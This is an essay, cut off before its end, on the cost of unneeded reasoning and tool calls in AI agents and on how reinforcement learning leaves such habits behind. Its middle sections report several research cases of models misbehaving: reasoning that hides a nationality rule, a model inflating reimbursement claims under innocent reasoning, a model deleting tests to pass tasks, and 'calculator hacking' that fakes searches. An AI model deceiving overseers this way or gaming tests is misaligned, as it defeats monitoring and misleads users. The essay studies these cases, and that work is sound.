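# The compute and cost burden of vestigial behaviors in deployed AI systems

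## What counts as vestigial behavior, and how AI use is billed

Vestigial behavior is anything an AI model does because that behavior was associated with reward in training, even though it no longer serves the task. The name extends the phrase "vestigial reasoning", from Biddulph's essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL*. For example, a model may keep reasoning after it has its answer, or call an outside tool and not use the result. Companies that sell access to large AI models charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so this behavior costs money every time it occurs. Someone who wants to cut that cost has to know how much of the bill is avoidable, and how much of the avoidable part comes from training rather than from a source that is easier to fix.

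Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to fix a function that confuses days with months. The model reads the file that contains the function, then reads it again, though nobody has changed it. It works out the fix in a few lines of private reasoning, then continues for several paragraphs, deriving the same fix again and restating its plan, before it edits the file. It runs the project's test, which passes, then runs it again on the same code. The test passes again, and the model reports that the function works.

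The system in this example is an agent, a model that works through a task over many turns, using tools. Each request to read the file or run the test is a tool call, a request to run something outside the model. The model only writes text. A program around it, the harness, carries out the call, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The private notes are the model's chain of thought, the text it writes to itself before it answers. *What Is Reasoning*, by the programmer Ronacher (2026), describes this as ordinary text that the model has learned to write into a scratchpad before its final answer, and that the provider's software routes away from the user. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the reasoning, tool calls, results and replies.

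On every turn, the harness sends the model a context, which is all the text the model reads: instructions, tool descriptions, and the record of earlier turns. Each turn adds to the record and the harness resends it, so the context grows as the work goes on, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains for the company's coding agent. The file that the model fetched twice is therefore in the context twice on every later turn. Providers measure this text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a 10-kilobyte web page is about 2,500 tokens.

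### How a useless habit can earn reward

Developers train models for this kind of work partly by reinforcement learning. In Biddulph's deliberately crude summary, this means sampling a few trajectories, scoring them, and adjusting the model to do more of what the high scorers did and less of what the low scorers did. The score is often an outcome-only reward, which depends on the final result and ignores how much work it took. Suppose the model attempts the date repair eight times and succeeds three times, and in two of those successes it happens to run the test twice. The adjustment doesn't separate the steps that led to success from the rest, so it makes every step of the successful trajectories more likely, including the second test. The reward doesn't discourage the extra test, because short and long successes get the same score. A length penalty, a term in the training reward that lowers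 the score of longer outputs, would discourage it, but Biddulph advises against one, arguing that it would also teach the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer tokens.

### Use, waste and vestige

Token use is the total number of tokens the model reads and writes in a run, all of which are billed. Token waste is the part of that total that could be removed without losing useful work, whatever its cause. Vestigial behavior is the part of the waste that training caused. These quantities are easy to confuse because providers report only the total.

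The definition of waste comes from *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes four recurring patterns found by reading agent trajectories by hand. The paper classes three of them as strict waste because they can generally be deleted outright: restating what is already in the context, fetching again what the agent already has, and padding text with preambles and narration. The fourth is the detour, which is exploration that was reasonable when the agent tried it but proved unnecessary. In the date repair, the second reading of the file is a duplicate fetch and most of the surplus reasoning is restatement. The second test is probably a duplicate fetch too, but if the project's tests pass and fail at random, a second pass gives some information. Some harnesses also shorten the history to save space, and if the harness had dropped the first copy of the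 file, the model would have needed the second, so a step can't be identified as waste by looking at it alone.

A long run may contain no waste. If an agent has to move two hundred files to a new programming interface, and it reads, edits and tests each file once, its trajectory will be very long but have no unnecessary steps. Zeng and colleagues found similar evidence when they ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons. The model wrote 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens per trajectory at the highest level as at the low one, but a language model used as a judge rated 66% of the reasoning at the highest level as not wasteful.

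Going from the high reasoning level to the highest brought no measurable gain in success. The extra tokens are not waste under the definition, because they contributed something to the trajectories they appeared in, but a buyer could have chosen the lower setting and done without them.

A worse gap in the definition is that it can miss futile work. When Zeng and colleagues cut off network access, agents kept retrying installations that could not succeed. Output rose substantially, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge treated each retry as reasonable on its own. A run can therefore have a low waste figure even if it should have stopped long before. It seems best to treat the figure as a measure of removable text, and to look separately for runs that had no chance of succeeding.

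Waste can also come from the prompt. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* describes a set-up for an older OpenAI model whose instructions demanded extra thoroughness. Once the developers toned those instructions down, the model became better at choosing when to use a tool and when to rely on its internal knowledge. Because the needless calls came from the instructions, labeling them vestigial would have led to retraining the model when editing the prompt was enough to reduce them.

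An incomplete prompt raises cost differently. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) gave Kimi K3 five programming tasks, each with descriptions of varying completeness. Cutting a full description down to a bare user story, a few sentences on who needs what and why, raised spending by 29.7%, with no measurable change in the share of tasks solved. This figure is a rough guide at most, because it comes from one model and five tasks, and the increase on one task was 115%. Smékal's interpretation is that, at low reasoning effort, the model used reasoning to fill in what the description left out. The added tokens were therefore not strictly waste, since removing that reasoning might well have made the run fail, but a better description would have avoided the extra spending.

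Harnesses cause waste too. Several of those that Zeng and colleagues compared started programming tasks in the wrong Python environment, so imports failed and the agent kept retrying. Kimi K3 would sometimes write out from memory what it took to be the project's original fix and later abandon it, and this happened at nearly the same rate under every harness. Zeng and colleagues attribute this pattern to the combination of model and task. It is a plausible candidate for a vestige, but its persistence across harnesses doesn't show that training once rewarded it.

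### The four billed categories

A model computes intermediate results for each token it reads and needs them to process later tokens. Prompt caching stores these results so that reading the same text again costs less. According to OpenAI's documentation, if any part of a prompt changes, the provider cannot reuse the stored results from that point on. Each input token is billed at one of three rates, depending on whether the provider processes it without storing the results, processes it and stores them, or reads them from storage. Output tokens are a fourth billing category. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's price list in late 2026.

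| Category | What falls in it | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | Text the model reads without help from the cache | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Cache write | Text the provider processes and stores for reuse | $10.00 (kept 30 minutes) | $10.00 (kept 5 minutes) |
| Cache read | Stored text that the model reads again | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Output | Everything the model writes, including reasoning and tool calls | $40.00 | $40.00 |

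An output token on GPT-6.2 Astra costs as much as a hundred tokens read from the cache. Whether tokens get the cache rate depends on how the harness arranges its prompts. If a harness puts the current time at the top of every prompt, the beginning changes each turn and everything after it loses the discount. On this model, those tokens then cost twenty times as much.

To see how the date repair falls into these categories, suppose the file has 2,500 tokens and the model writes 800 tokens of reasoning after reaching the answer. These sizes are invented but plausible. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, storing the second copy of the file costs 2.5 cents, and reading it back on three later turns adds 0.3 cents. The surplus reasoning costs more, at 3.2 cents, though it is less than a third as long as the file. The repeated test costs 0.3 cents for the 50 tokens of the call and the 100 tokens of the result.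 But it also adds a turn, and the model reads the whole context again on each turn. If the context has reached 20,000 tokens, that reading costs 0.8 cents even when all of it comes from the cache. Fetching the file a second time also added a turn, with the same kind of charge. Zeng and colleagues count only text the model writes as waste, so their figures would include the request for the second copy but not the 2,500 tokens returned.

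Providers bill hidden reasoning as output. In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a response uses 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning that the customer never sees. A customer can pay for a response with no visible text if the reasoning uses up the output limit. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that customers pay for the full reasoning even when they receive only a short summary or none of it, so the billed count does not match the visible text. On such models, output is the most expensive category, and it includes text that customers cannot check for waste. Zeng and colleagues could measure waste in complete reasoning only on Kimi K3, which exposes all of it.

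Researchers disagree over whether input or output makes up most of an agent's bill. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that input makes up most of the cost of coding agents, even with caching. In Smékal's runs, output was 2.7% of the tokens and 51.1% of the cost, so input still accounted for almost half the cost. That split depends on a cache that supplied 96.3% of the input, and Smékal warns that it will differ with other prices and rates of reuse. Estimators therefore have to calculate the split from their own records.

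Some charges fall outside the four categories. Both companies charge $10 per thousand web searches in addition to token charges, so a repeated search costs one cent plus the tokens for its results. Anthropic also charges eight cents an hour to run agents on its managed service.

### The order of the job

Reviewers read trajectories, or have another model read them, and mark the steps that look unnecessary. These steps are only candidates until they pass a removal test, in which reviewers delete the suspected piece and check whether the result changes. They then trace the cause, because the remedy depends on it. The person who wrote a bad prompt can fix it the same afternoon, a faulty harness needs a software patch, and a trained habit may call for further training or a workaround.

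The next step is pricing. The useful unit is the cost per successful task, which is the average cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed. Measuring only the cost per run would make an agent that gives up early look cheap. It makes sense to cut behaviors only after pricing them, and someone then has to check that the agent can still do what it did before.

Anyone who cuts a model's reasoning also has to check that people can still oversee the model. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's misbehavior from its chain of thought and its actions, and cutting the reasoning removes some of what the observer reads. Faithfulness, a related property, is whether a chain of thought states what led to the answer. Biddulph argues that a chain of thought can give the true reason for an answer and still be vestigial, because the model would have reached the same answer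 without writing it down. Deleting such text can leave the answer unchanged and would save money, but it may also remove the only place where a person could read the reason.

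## How training leaves unneeded behavior behind

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph explains that reasoning can spread during reinforcement learning merely because it accompanies success, like the second test in the date repair. He had previously assumed that training would make a model's reasoning efficient, with every token helping toward the answer. He compares the unneeded reasoning to the vestigial organs that evolution leaves in animals.

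Some of this reasoning may have been useful at first. Early in training, a model that writes down the decisive fact is more likely to answer correctly, and the update reinforces the writing along with the answer. Later the model may learn to reach the answer without written steps, in a single forward pass (the round of computation that produces each token). From then on, attempts with and without the written steps earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor dropping them. In Biddulph's account, the two ways of reaching the answer compete during training, and the model keeps whatever mixture it has when training settles.

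This is easiest to picture for tasks that a model can solve in one pass. When a commenter asked about longer tasks, such as a twenty-line proof, Biddulph replied that the same thing could happen in pieces. A model might be able to do five steps at a time and still write out all twenty.

### The loan-approval test

Biddulph's main evidence comes from a toy environment. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to approve or reject invented loan applications. Each application listed the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses, but the correct decision depended only on nationality, with Canadians approved and Americans rejected. The model had to write its reasoning and then a recommendation. It earned two points for a correct recommendation and up to one more for following the required format.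 The reward did not depend on the length of the reasoning.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. Its recommendations matched the rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but its reasoning cited income, employment and creditworthiness, and never nationality.

Arditi ran a further test for Biddulph, forcing the trained model to skip the reasoning and begin its reply with the recommendation. The recommendations matched the rule 73.6% of the time when the instructions still asked for reasoning, and 81.3% when the instructions asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial, because the model can do without it most of the time. He guesses that the drop occurred because the model had never had to answer this way in training.

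The figures support him less than they seem to. About half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would match the rule about 50% of the time. When the trained model answered immediately, it kept a little under half of its advantage over guessing with the first set of instructions and a little under two thirds with the second. Deleting its reasoning to save money would have raised its error rate from one in 200 to about one in four or five.

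Unfamiliarity may well explain part of the drop. The score was higher when the instructions matched what the model had to do, which fits Biddulph's guess. But the reasoning may also have affected the recommendations, and Arditi and colleagues had already found evidence that it did. They took 1,200 responses in which the reasoning never mentioned nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt, left the reasoning as it was, and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If they had depended directly on the nationality in the prompt, nearly all would have flipped.

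Nationality affected the model's reasoning itself. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, the applicant was 65 and spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model described the deficit as a minor concern when the applicant was Canadian, but as a sign of financial strain when he was American, and it rated the American's risk of default as relatively high.

The two experiments are compatible if the model learned two ways to get from nationality to recommendation. One uses slanted reasoning and dominates when that reasoning is present. The other is direct and works less reliably when the reasoning is missing. The written reasoning is vestigial in the sense that the task doesn't require it, since a model of this size could surely learn such a simple rule without it. But this model still relies on what it writes, so removing the text safely would probably take some retraining.

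The comments on Biddulph's essay include a cleaner example, though without figures. A commenter had trained a model to file reimbursement claims, rewarding it for getting more money and penalizing it for openly planning to lie. The trained model inflated its claims while writing innocent reasoning, and it kept inflating them when the commenter deleted all of the reasoning.

### Correlation with reward

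The loan experiments also test more directly the claim that training reinforces whatever accompanies reward. Arditi and colleagues repeated the training with other hidden rules, based on attributes such as gender, age, education or net income. For each rule, they measured how often the untrained model used the attribute in its reasoning and whether it was more often right when it did. Training tended to increase the use of an attribute when that use was associated with correct answers, and to suppress it when it was associated with wrong ones.

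If the hidden rule is to approve applicants who earn more than they spend, a model that discusses income will usually reach the right decision, and training reinforces the discussion. If the rule is reversed, discussing income usually leads to the wrong decision, so most successful attempts ignore income or play it down, perhaps by dwelling on the applicant's master's degree. Training then reinforces talk about the degree, even though it has nothing to do with the rule.

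Biddulph's argument predicts this, but the evidence is thin. The shifts were modest and all came from one model. A second language model judged whether a response relied on an attribute, and Arditi and colleagues concede that such reliance is hard to define. They call the study preliminary.

Biddulph applies the same reasoning to an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When the reward depended only on the outcome, the model briefly wrote down its plan to delete the tests and then did so. When training also penalized reasoning that mentioned the trick, the model wrote what looked like a very long attempt at the real problem, then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph speculates that early in training, the model attempted the problems and cheated only when it got stuck. The penalty would then have removed the attempts that mentioned the trick,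 so those that still scored well began with a long stretch of honest-looking work. If he is right, the penalty failed to stop the cheating and made it use more tokens.

### The length-penalty objection

One commenter expected vestigial reasoning mostly to disappear if developers pushed hard to shorten a model's reasoning with a length penalty, the reward otherwise depended only on outcomes, and the inputs resembled those in training. The commenter attributed Biddulph's examples to models in unfamiliar situations or to training that also penalized the content of the reasoning, and added that some models, such as DeepSeek's R1, reason excessively because their training had no length penalty.

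Biddulph largely agreed. He said a length penalty would probably fix the problem, but that it technically supervises the reasoning, so the reward would no longer depend only on the outcome. He still worried that the penalty would encourage hidden meaning in the reasoning, and suggested that someone measure how much. Paraphrasing each sentence of the reasoning during training might be enough to prevent this. He also argued that vestigial reasoning has some value. With a length penalty, the loan model would probably end up writing nothing, whereas its leftover reasoning gives some unreliable information about how it used to reach decisions.

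The concession narrows the claim considerably. Vestigial reasoning is to be expected when training doesn't penalize length, and how much of it a given model has depends on how the developer trained that model. Biddulph's argument can't provide a figure for a cost estimate.

### A theorem about when to stop

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to show that outcome-only reward leads to excessive reasoning whatever the model or training algorithm. They represent reasoning as a sequence of steps, at each of which the model can try to advance, idle or stop. An attempt to advance succeeds with a fixed probability *p*, regardless of what happened before. Idling, which includes restating and rechecking, contributes nothing. The problem requires *K* successful advances, and the reward is 1 if the model has made at least that many when it stops and 0 otherwise. Their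 theorem is that no policy (a rule for choosing the next step) with a finite expected number of steps can earn the highest possible expected reward.

Suppose a problem needs one successful advance and each attempt has an even chance of producing it. A model that always stops after three attempts fails one time in eight, and one that always stops after ten fails about one time in a thousand. Each further attempt improves the odds and carries no penalty, so there is no best place to stop.

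As stated, however, the theorem is false for a model that can tell when it has succeeded. In the same example, a model that stops at its first success succeeds with probability 1 and needs two attempts on average. For a problem that needs *K* advances, the average is *K*/*p* attempts, which is also finite. The proof doesn't cover such policies because it assumes that the number of attempts is independent of their outcomes, which isn't true of a model that stops on success. Yet the superior policy constructed in the proof continues until it has *K* successes, so it has to recognize them.

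The theorem holds for a model that gets no information about whether its steps worked. Real models get some, since they can check part of their work, but a wrong answer can still look right. A weaker claim holds for them: if the reward doesn't penalize length, a model that is unsure of its answer can gain by continuing and loses nothing. That would explain repeated checking, but not idle steps, which neither raise nor lower the reward in this model of reasoning. Biddulph's argument explains idle steps better, because a habit that doesn't affect the reward will stay in place if it happened to accompany success.

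Zhai and colleagues also assume that a model can write indefinitely. Every real model has a length limit, and they acknowledge that this limit keeps reasoning finite in practice. The theorem's logic then implies that an uncertain model should write until it reaches the limit, but real models usually stop far earlier. On the competition mathematics problems in the same paper, about half of DeepSeek-R1's attempts ran to fewer than roughly 500 words, so something other than the limit must have ended them.

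A length limit can discourage long outputs even when reward depends only on the outcome, because a model that runs out of room before answering gets no reward. Biddulph uses this to explain why OpenAI's test-deleting model dropped words like "the" and "is" from its reasoning. The model may have exceeded the limit often enough to learn to leave out small words, without learning to leave out useless lines of thought.

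A real model can reach the right answer and then abandon it, which contradicts another assumption, that further reasoning never undoes progress. Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's attempts at the competition problems by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its third and fourth shortest tenths and 44.4% in its longest. A much smaller model trained to imitate it fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was still right 84.4% of the time in its longest tenth. Hard problems produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, so these figures don't prove that the extra length did harm, but they make it difficult to assume that extra length always helps.

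*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) provides the clearest counterexample, from models that answer questions about sound recordings. Under an ordinary outcome reward, response length fell almost to zero during training because the model learned to give terse answers that scored well without any reasoning. When the researchers rewarded good reasoning steps and left out the length penalty, responses grew uncontrollably. An outcome-only reward can therefore produce too little reasoning as well as too much. Which one occurs depends on what earns reward in the task and how the training algorithm distributes that reward across tokens.

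### Why wrong answers get longer

Both the loan experiment and the audio study used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and scores each one against the group's average, giving better answers a positive score and worse ones a negative score. In its standard form, it divides each score by the number of tokens in the answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a source of bias. A wrong answer with a score of -1 receives -0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long but only -0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore penalizes each token of the long answer less, so among wrong answers the model comes to favor long ones. For right answers the effect is reversed, because short ones get more reinforcement per token.

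DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses during training, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that a bias in the training method is part of the reason. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) more generally disputes that such growth shows a model is learning to reason. In its experiments, a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. This suggests that the extra length comes from how training treats wrong answers.

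*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for PPO, another widely used algorithm. Whenever a PPO setting called λ is below 1, the algorithm favors longer responses if the reward is negative and shorter ones if it is positive. λ controls how much the final reward affects earlier tokens. At λ = 1, it affects every token equally. At the common value of 0.95, the effect shrinks by 5% with each token further from the end, so most of it falls on the last few dozen tokens. The total effect is therefore roughly fixed, and averaging it over a longer answer leaves less per token. If we ignore the algorithm's own running predictions of the reward, a final reward of -1 gives an average of about -0.2 per token over 100 tokens and -0.02 over 1,000.

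The same researchers tested this by training a model on problems so hard that it never solved any of them. Wand AI's *From Prolixity to Precision* reports that every attempt earned the same negative reward, yet the responses grew steadily longer. The model can't have been learning that longer reasoning leads to correct answers, because it never got one right. In another experiment, they trained on sets of four competition problems, with some sets harder than others. On the easier sets, where the model initially succeeded in up to 37.5% of attempts, responses became shorter as accuracy improved. On the hardest set, where it initially succeeded in about 6%, responses became longer.

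Length that arises in this way can spread to correct answers. Wand AI notes that a model that keeps writing will sometimes reach the right answer by chance, and training then reinforces the whole response, however long it is. Biddulph's mechanism then applies. The original lengthening is vestigial only in a loose sense, because long wrong answers never earned reward and were only penalized less than short ones.

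The effect on response length can be small. *R²PO* (2026) tests a model on 100 grade-school math problems early in GRPO training and again later. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, about 5%, while right answers stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance each other. It matters more in the GSPO variant, where right answers dominate the updates and responses tend to shrink. The size and direction of the effect therefore depend on the algorithm and on how often the model failed in training.

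Waste may be concentrated in failed runs. A review of only successful trajectories would miss that waste, even though the cost per successful task includes the cost of the failures.

### Calculator hacking

Few deployed models come with enough information to trace a behavior back to the reward that produced it. OpenAI has published two cases where this is partly possible.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its rate in that model was the highest of any misaligned behavior the company tracked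 across several GPT-5 releases.

OpenAI classes these unneeded web tool calls as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. The calls don't help with the task or benefit the user, and they make an answer look better researched than it is. Rewarding a model for using the web tool, regardless of how the model used it, would produce this pattern, but the measurements don't show which reward was responsible.

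The habit persisted beyond the model in which it appeared. Williams and colleagues found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 ChatGPT turns with GPT-5.2 and in 35.2 with GPT-5.4. They had tried to forecast the GPT-5.4 rate by having that model write the next reply in real conversations with the older model. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the actual rate and their largest error. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated setting and the live one.

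OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among deceptive behaviors. According to the card, the simulated rates for such behaviors suggested that very significant increases in misconduct were unlikely, but the live rate of this one roughly tripled. Tests outside the live product can therefore miss most of a trained habit, which is a reason to look for waste in production records where possible.

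Calculator hacking occurs in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns, or about one in 2,800. Even if each case involved a web search at OpenAI's developer price of one cent, the total would be about 35 cents per 100,000 turns. That cost would be negligible, but the behavior still matters because it misleads users.

### The goblin habit

The other case concerns vocabulary, and OpenAI traced it much further. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses.

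Instructions alone didn't explain why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The signal unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors because they counted as playful, and playfulness was what it was meant to reward.

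The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions rose during training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through reused data. Developers often train models to imitate responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning, a step called supervised fine-tuning. If some of those responses mention goblins, the next round of training directly teaches the model to mention them, even without the original reward. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples of both words, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

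In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had a Nerdy setting. As a workaround, OpenAI gave its coding agent an instruction to avoid them, which adds a little compute because the model has to process the instruction on every turn.

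A few stray mentions of goblins add almost nothing to a bill, but more expensive habits, such as restating a plan or running a test twice, can arise the same way. A developer who finds no current reward for a behavior can't rule out training as the cause, because the model may have learned it from an earlier model's text.

### Calls to a missing calculator

A behavior can also become unneeded when the model's environment changes. In a small course project at Stanford, students trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to combine three or four given numbers into a target number. They first trained it to imitate a larger model that often used a calculator, then used reinforcement learning with a calculator always available. With the calculator, the model solved 54% of test problems on a single try.

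The students then switched the calculator off, and the success rate fell to 3.6%. About two thirds of the attempts still contained calls to it. In one, the model wrote 135 calls in a row and reached its output limit without giving an answer. A model trained from the same starting point without the calculator solved 37% of the problems with the calculator off, so a model of this size was capable of the task.

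The experiment covered 50 test problems, with one training run per condition. The collapse also depended on the imitation stage. When the students used far fewer examples, the model learned how to call the calculator but rarely did so, and reinforcement learning with the calculator then caused no collapse. Where the collapse did occur, reinforcement learning seems to have entrenched a habit the model already had.

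Companies often change the tools around their models, so the same thing could happen on a larger scale when an operator removes or replaces a tool. The students prevented it in their own setting by making the calculator available less and less often during training and withdrawing it entirely for the last third. Their model then made no calls to the missing calculator and solved 37% of the problems, the same share as the model trained without one.

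## Finding waste in agent records and testing it by removal

The Stanford students could easily count useless calls because every call to a calculator they had switched off was useless. But with most agent records, someone has to pick out the steps that look unnecessary and then show that the agent could have done without them. Zeng and colleagues built a procedure that does both. They record every exchange between the harness and the model, have a second model mark the text that could be removed, and recount the tokens without it. To check the marks, they delete the marked text and let the agent carry on.

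### Recording the run

A harness normally sends its requests straight to the provider. Zeng and colleagues route them through a proxy, a program that forwards each request and saves a copy of it and the reply. The harness keeps its own prompts, tools and control loop. A small patch labels each request with its task and trial so that the copies can later be sorted into runs. If a harness can't attach labels, the researchers start a separate proxy for each task.

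The copies contain the full text of each request and reply, along with the provider's token counts for each of the four billed categories. The proxy doesn't interact with the tools, but it captures their results because the harness includes each result in the next request. A company that already logs the full text of its model calls has most of what it needs.

### Marking removable text

The judge is a language model that reads the whole trajectory in order, including the user's messages and the tool results. It marks only the agent's reasoning, visible replies and tool calls. Its instructions are to quote every passage that could be removed without changing the outcome and to assign each one to a pattern.

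| Pattern | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | Repeats information that is already in its context | Copies out a refund policy from its instructions |
| Duplicate fetching | Repeats a call for information that it already has and that has not changed | Reads a file again that nobody has edited |
| Padding | Writes text that does not advance the task | Expresses sympathy at length before handling a customer's request |
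| Detour | Explores something reasonable that proves unnecessary | Tries a plausible approach and abandons it, or looks up a fact it never uses |

Some sentences and actions are hard to classify. If an airline agent writes that basic economy tickets are not refundable, and its instructions already contain that rule, the sentence is restatement. If it writes that this particular booking is basic economy and therefore not refundable, it has applied the rule to reach a new conclusion, so the sentence stays. Running a test again after an edit is not a duplicate, because the earlier result no longer holds. When a customer has asked the agent to double-check something, the judge is supposed to mark the repeated lookup as a detour, the milder verdict.

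Some of the instructions guard against careless marking. The judge must copy each quotation word for word, and if the software can't find the quotation in the trajectory, it records a fabrication instead of a finding. The judge must also describe what the unmarked text does and which turn uses it. The judge isn't told whether the run succeeded, so it can't mark everything in a failed run as waste just because the run failed.

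Other instructions push the judge to mark more. It has to mark every removable stretch, and leaving a passage unmarked counts as a claim that every character in it was necessary. These instructions probably raise the total, which is one reason the marks need testing.

The software then deletes the marked text and counts the remaining tokens. The waste is the drop in token count. To check the counts, Zeng and colleagues compared their reconstructed totals with the output providers reported, and the two matched closely.

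### Detours and hindsight

An agent can avoid restating, duplicate fetching and padding when they happen, because it already has the information or has nothing to add. But an agent on a detour usually can't know that it is on one.

In an example from *TrajEvolve* (2026), an agent in a simulated household has to find an object, clean it and deliver it. The agent searches two drawers first. *TrajEvolve* tests an action by deleting it and replaying the others in the simulator, and calls the action necessary if the task then fails. The test classes the drawer searches as redundant because the agent can complete the task without them. But the agent had to look somewhere, because it didn't already know where the object was.

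Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, avoid this problem by judging an action only by what the agent knew beforehand. Under their definition, searching a drawer the agent has already seen to be empty is redundant, but searching an unchecked drawer is not if the agent doesn't know where the object is. Zeng and colleagues do count the search of an unchecked drawer, but in a separate column.

I think their arrangement is more useful for estimating costs, as long as nobody adds the columns together and treats the total as a saving.

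Developers can cut strict waste by having the agent write or fetch less. Cutting detours requires better information, and Zeng and colleagues suggest giving the agent clearer tool descriptions and notes from earlier runs.

### Deleting the marks and resuming

Zeng and colleagues tested the marks on Kimi K3, whose reasoning they could read and edit in full. They used tasks from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software issues from GitHub, and MCP-Atlas has open-ended tasks that involve a large set of unfamiliar tools. They chose a point in a run, deleted all the strict waste up to that point, and had the agent continue from the next turn.

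| Benchmark | Point of deletion | Median tokens deleted | Share of the agent's earlier text | Solved, original | Solved, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% of the run | 350 | 19.8% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50% of the run | 649 | 14.2% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% of the run | 813 | 15.9% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 1 | 111 | 47.5% | 75.3% | 65.6% |
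| MCP-Atlas | After turn 2 | 163 | 40.8% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 3 | 281 | 32.0% | 71.8% | 73.2% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate didn't change. A few individual runs had different outcomes. At the 25% point, for instance, three went from solved to unsolved and three went the other way, which looks like ordinary randomness.

The first turn on MCP-Atlas is different, with nine runs going from solved to unsolved and none improving. If the deletions had made no difference, a change in either direction would have been equally likely, and the chance of all nine going the same way would have been about 1 in 256. The deletions were short, but they removed almost half of what the model had written so far.

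Zeng and colleagues note the exception without explaining it. One possible cause is that the judge's instructions class reading the request back as restatement, even when the agent begins with it. On an open-ended task, the model may use that opening to decide which parts of the request to pursue and in what order. By the second turn, its actions would already reflect those choices, so removing the text would do less harm. Whatever the cause, anyone who prunes reasoning should leave the first turn alone or test it separately.

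### Checking the next action

Success is a coarse measure, since an agent can take a worse step and recover. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested whether a deletion changed what the agent did next. For each sampled turn, they had the model write the next turn 16 times with the marked text removed from the reasoning of earlier turns, and 16 times with the record intact.

To compare two actions, they split each into its set of tokens and calculated the distance as 1 minus the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in both. If we treat words as tokens, "read dates.py" and "read months.py" share one of three, so the distance is two thirds. The shift between the two groups of 16 is then

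shift = 2 × (average distance between groups) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second).

The shift is close to zero when the groups contain the same mix of actions. To see whether a shift was larger than chance would produce, it was compared with the shifts from 2,000 random groupings of the 32 actions.

On SWE-bench Verified, deleting the marked text significantly changed the next action in 3.0% of turns, compared with 25.0% for deleting all earlier reasoning. The significance threshold would flag about 5% of turns by chance, so individual turns show no sign of an effect. Pooling the turns did reveal an effect, but it was only 1.8% as large as the natural variation among the model's own attempts.

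On MCP-Atlas, the figures were 10.5% and 37.9%. That is about twice the chance rate, so some of the text the judge marked there was probably influencing the agent.

### Pruning while the agent works

The most demanding test deleted text during the run. At each turn, a judge read the new reasoning and removed restatement and padding. The model then rewrote its reply and tool call from the shortened reasoning, and the shortened version went into the record. The judge couldn't mark detours, because they often become apparent only later, and it didn't remove duplicate fetches, because they are tool calls.

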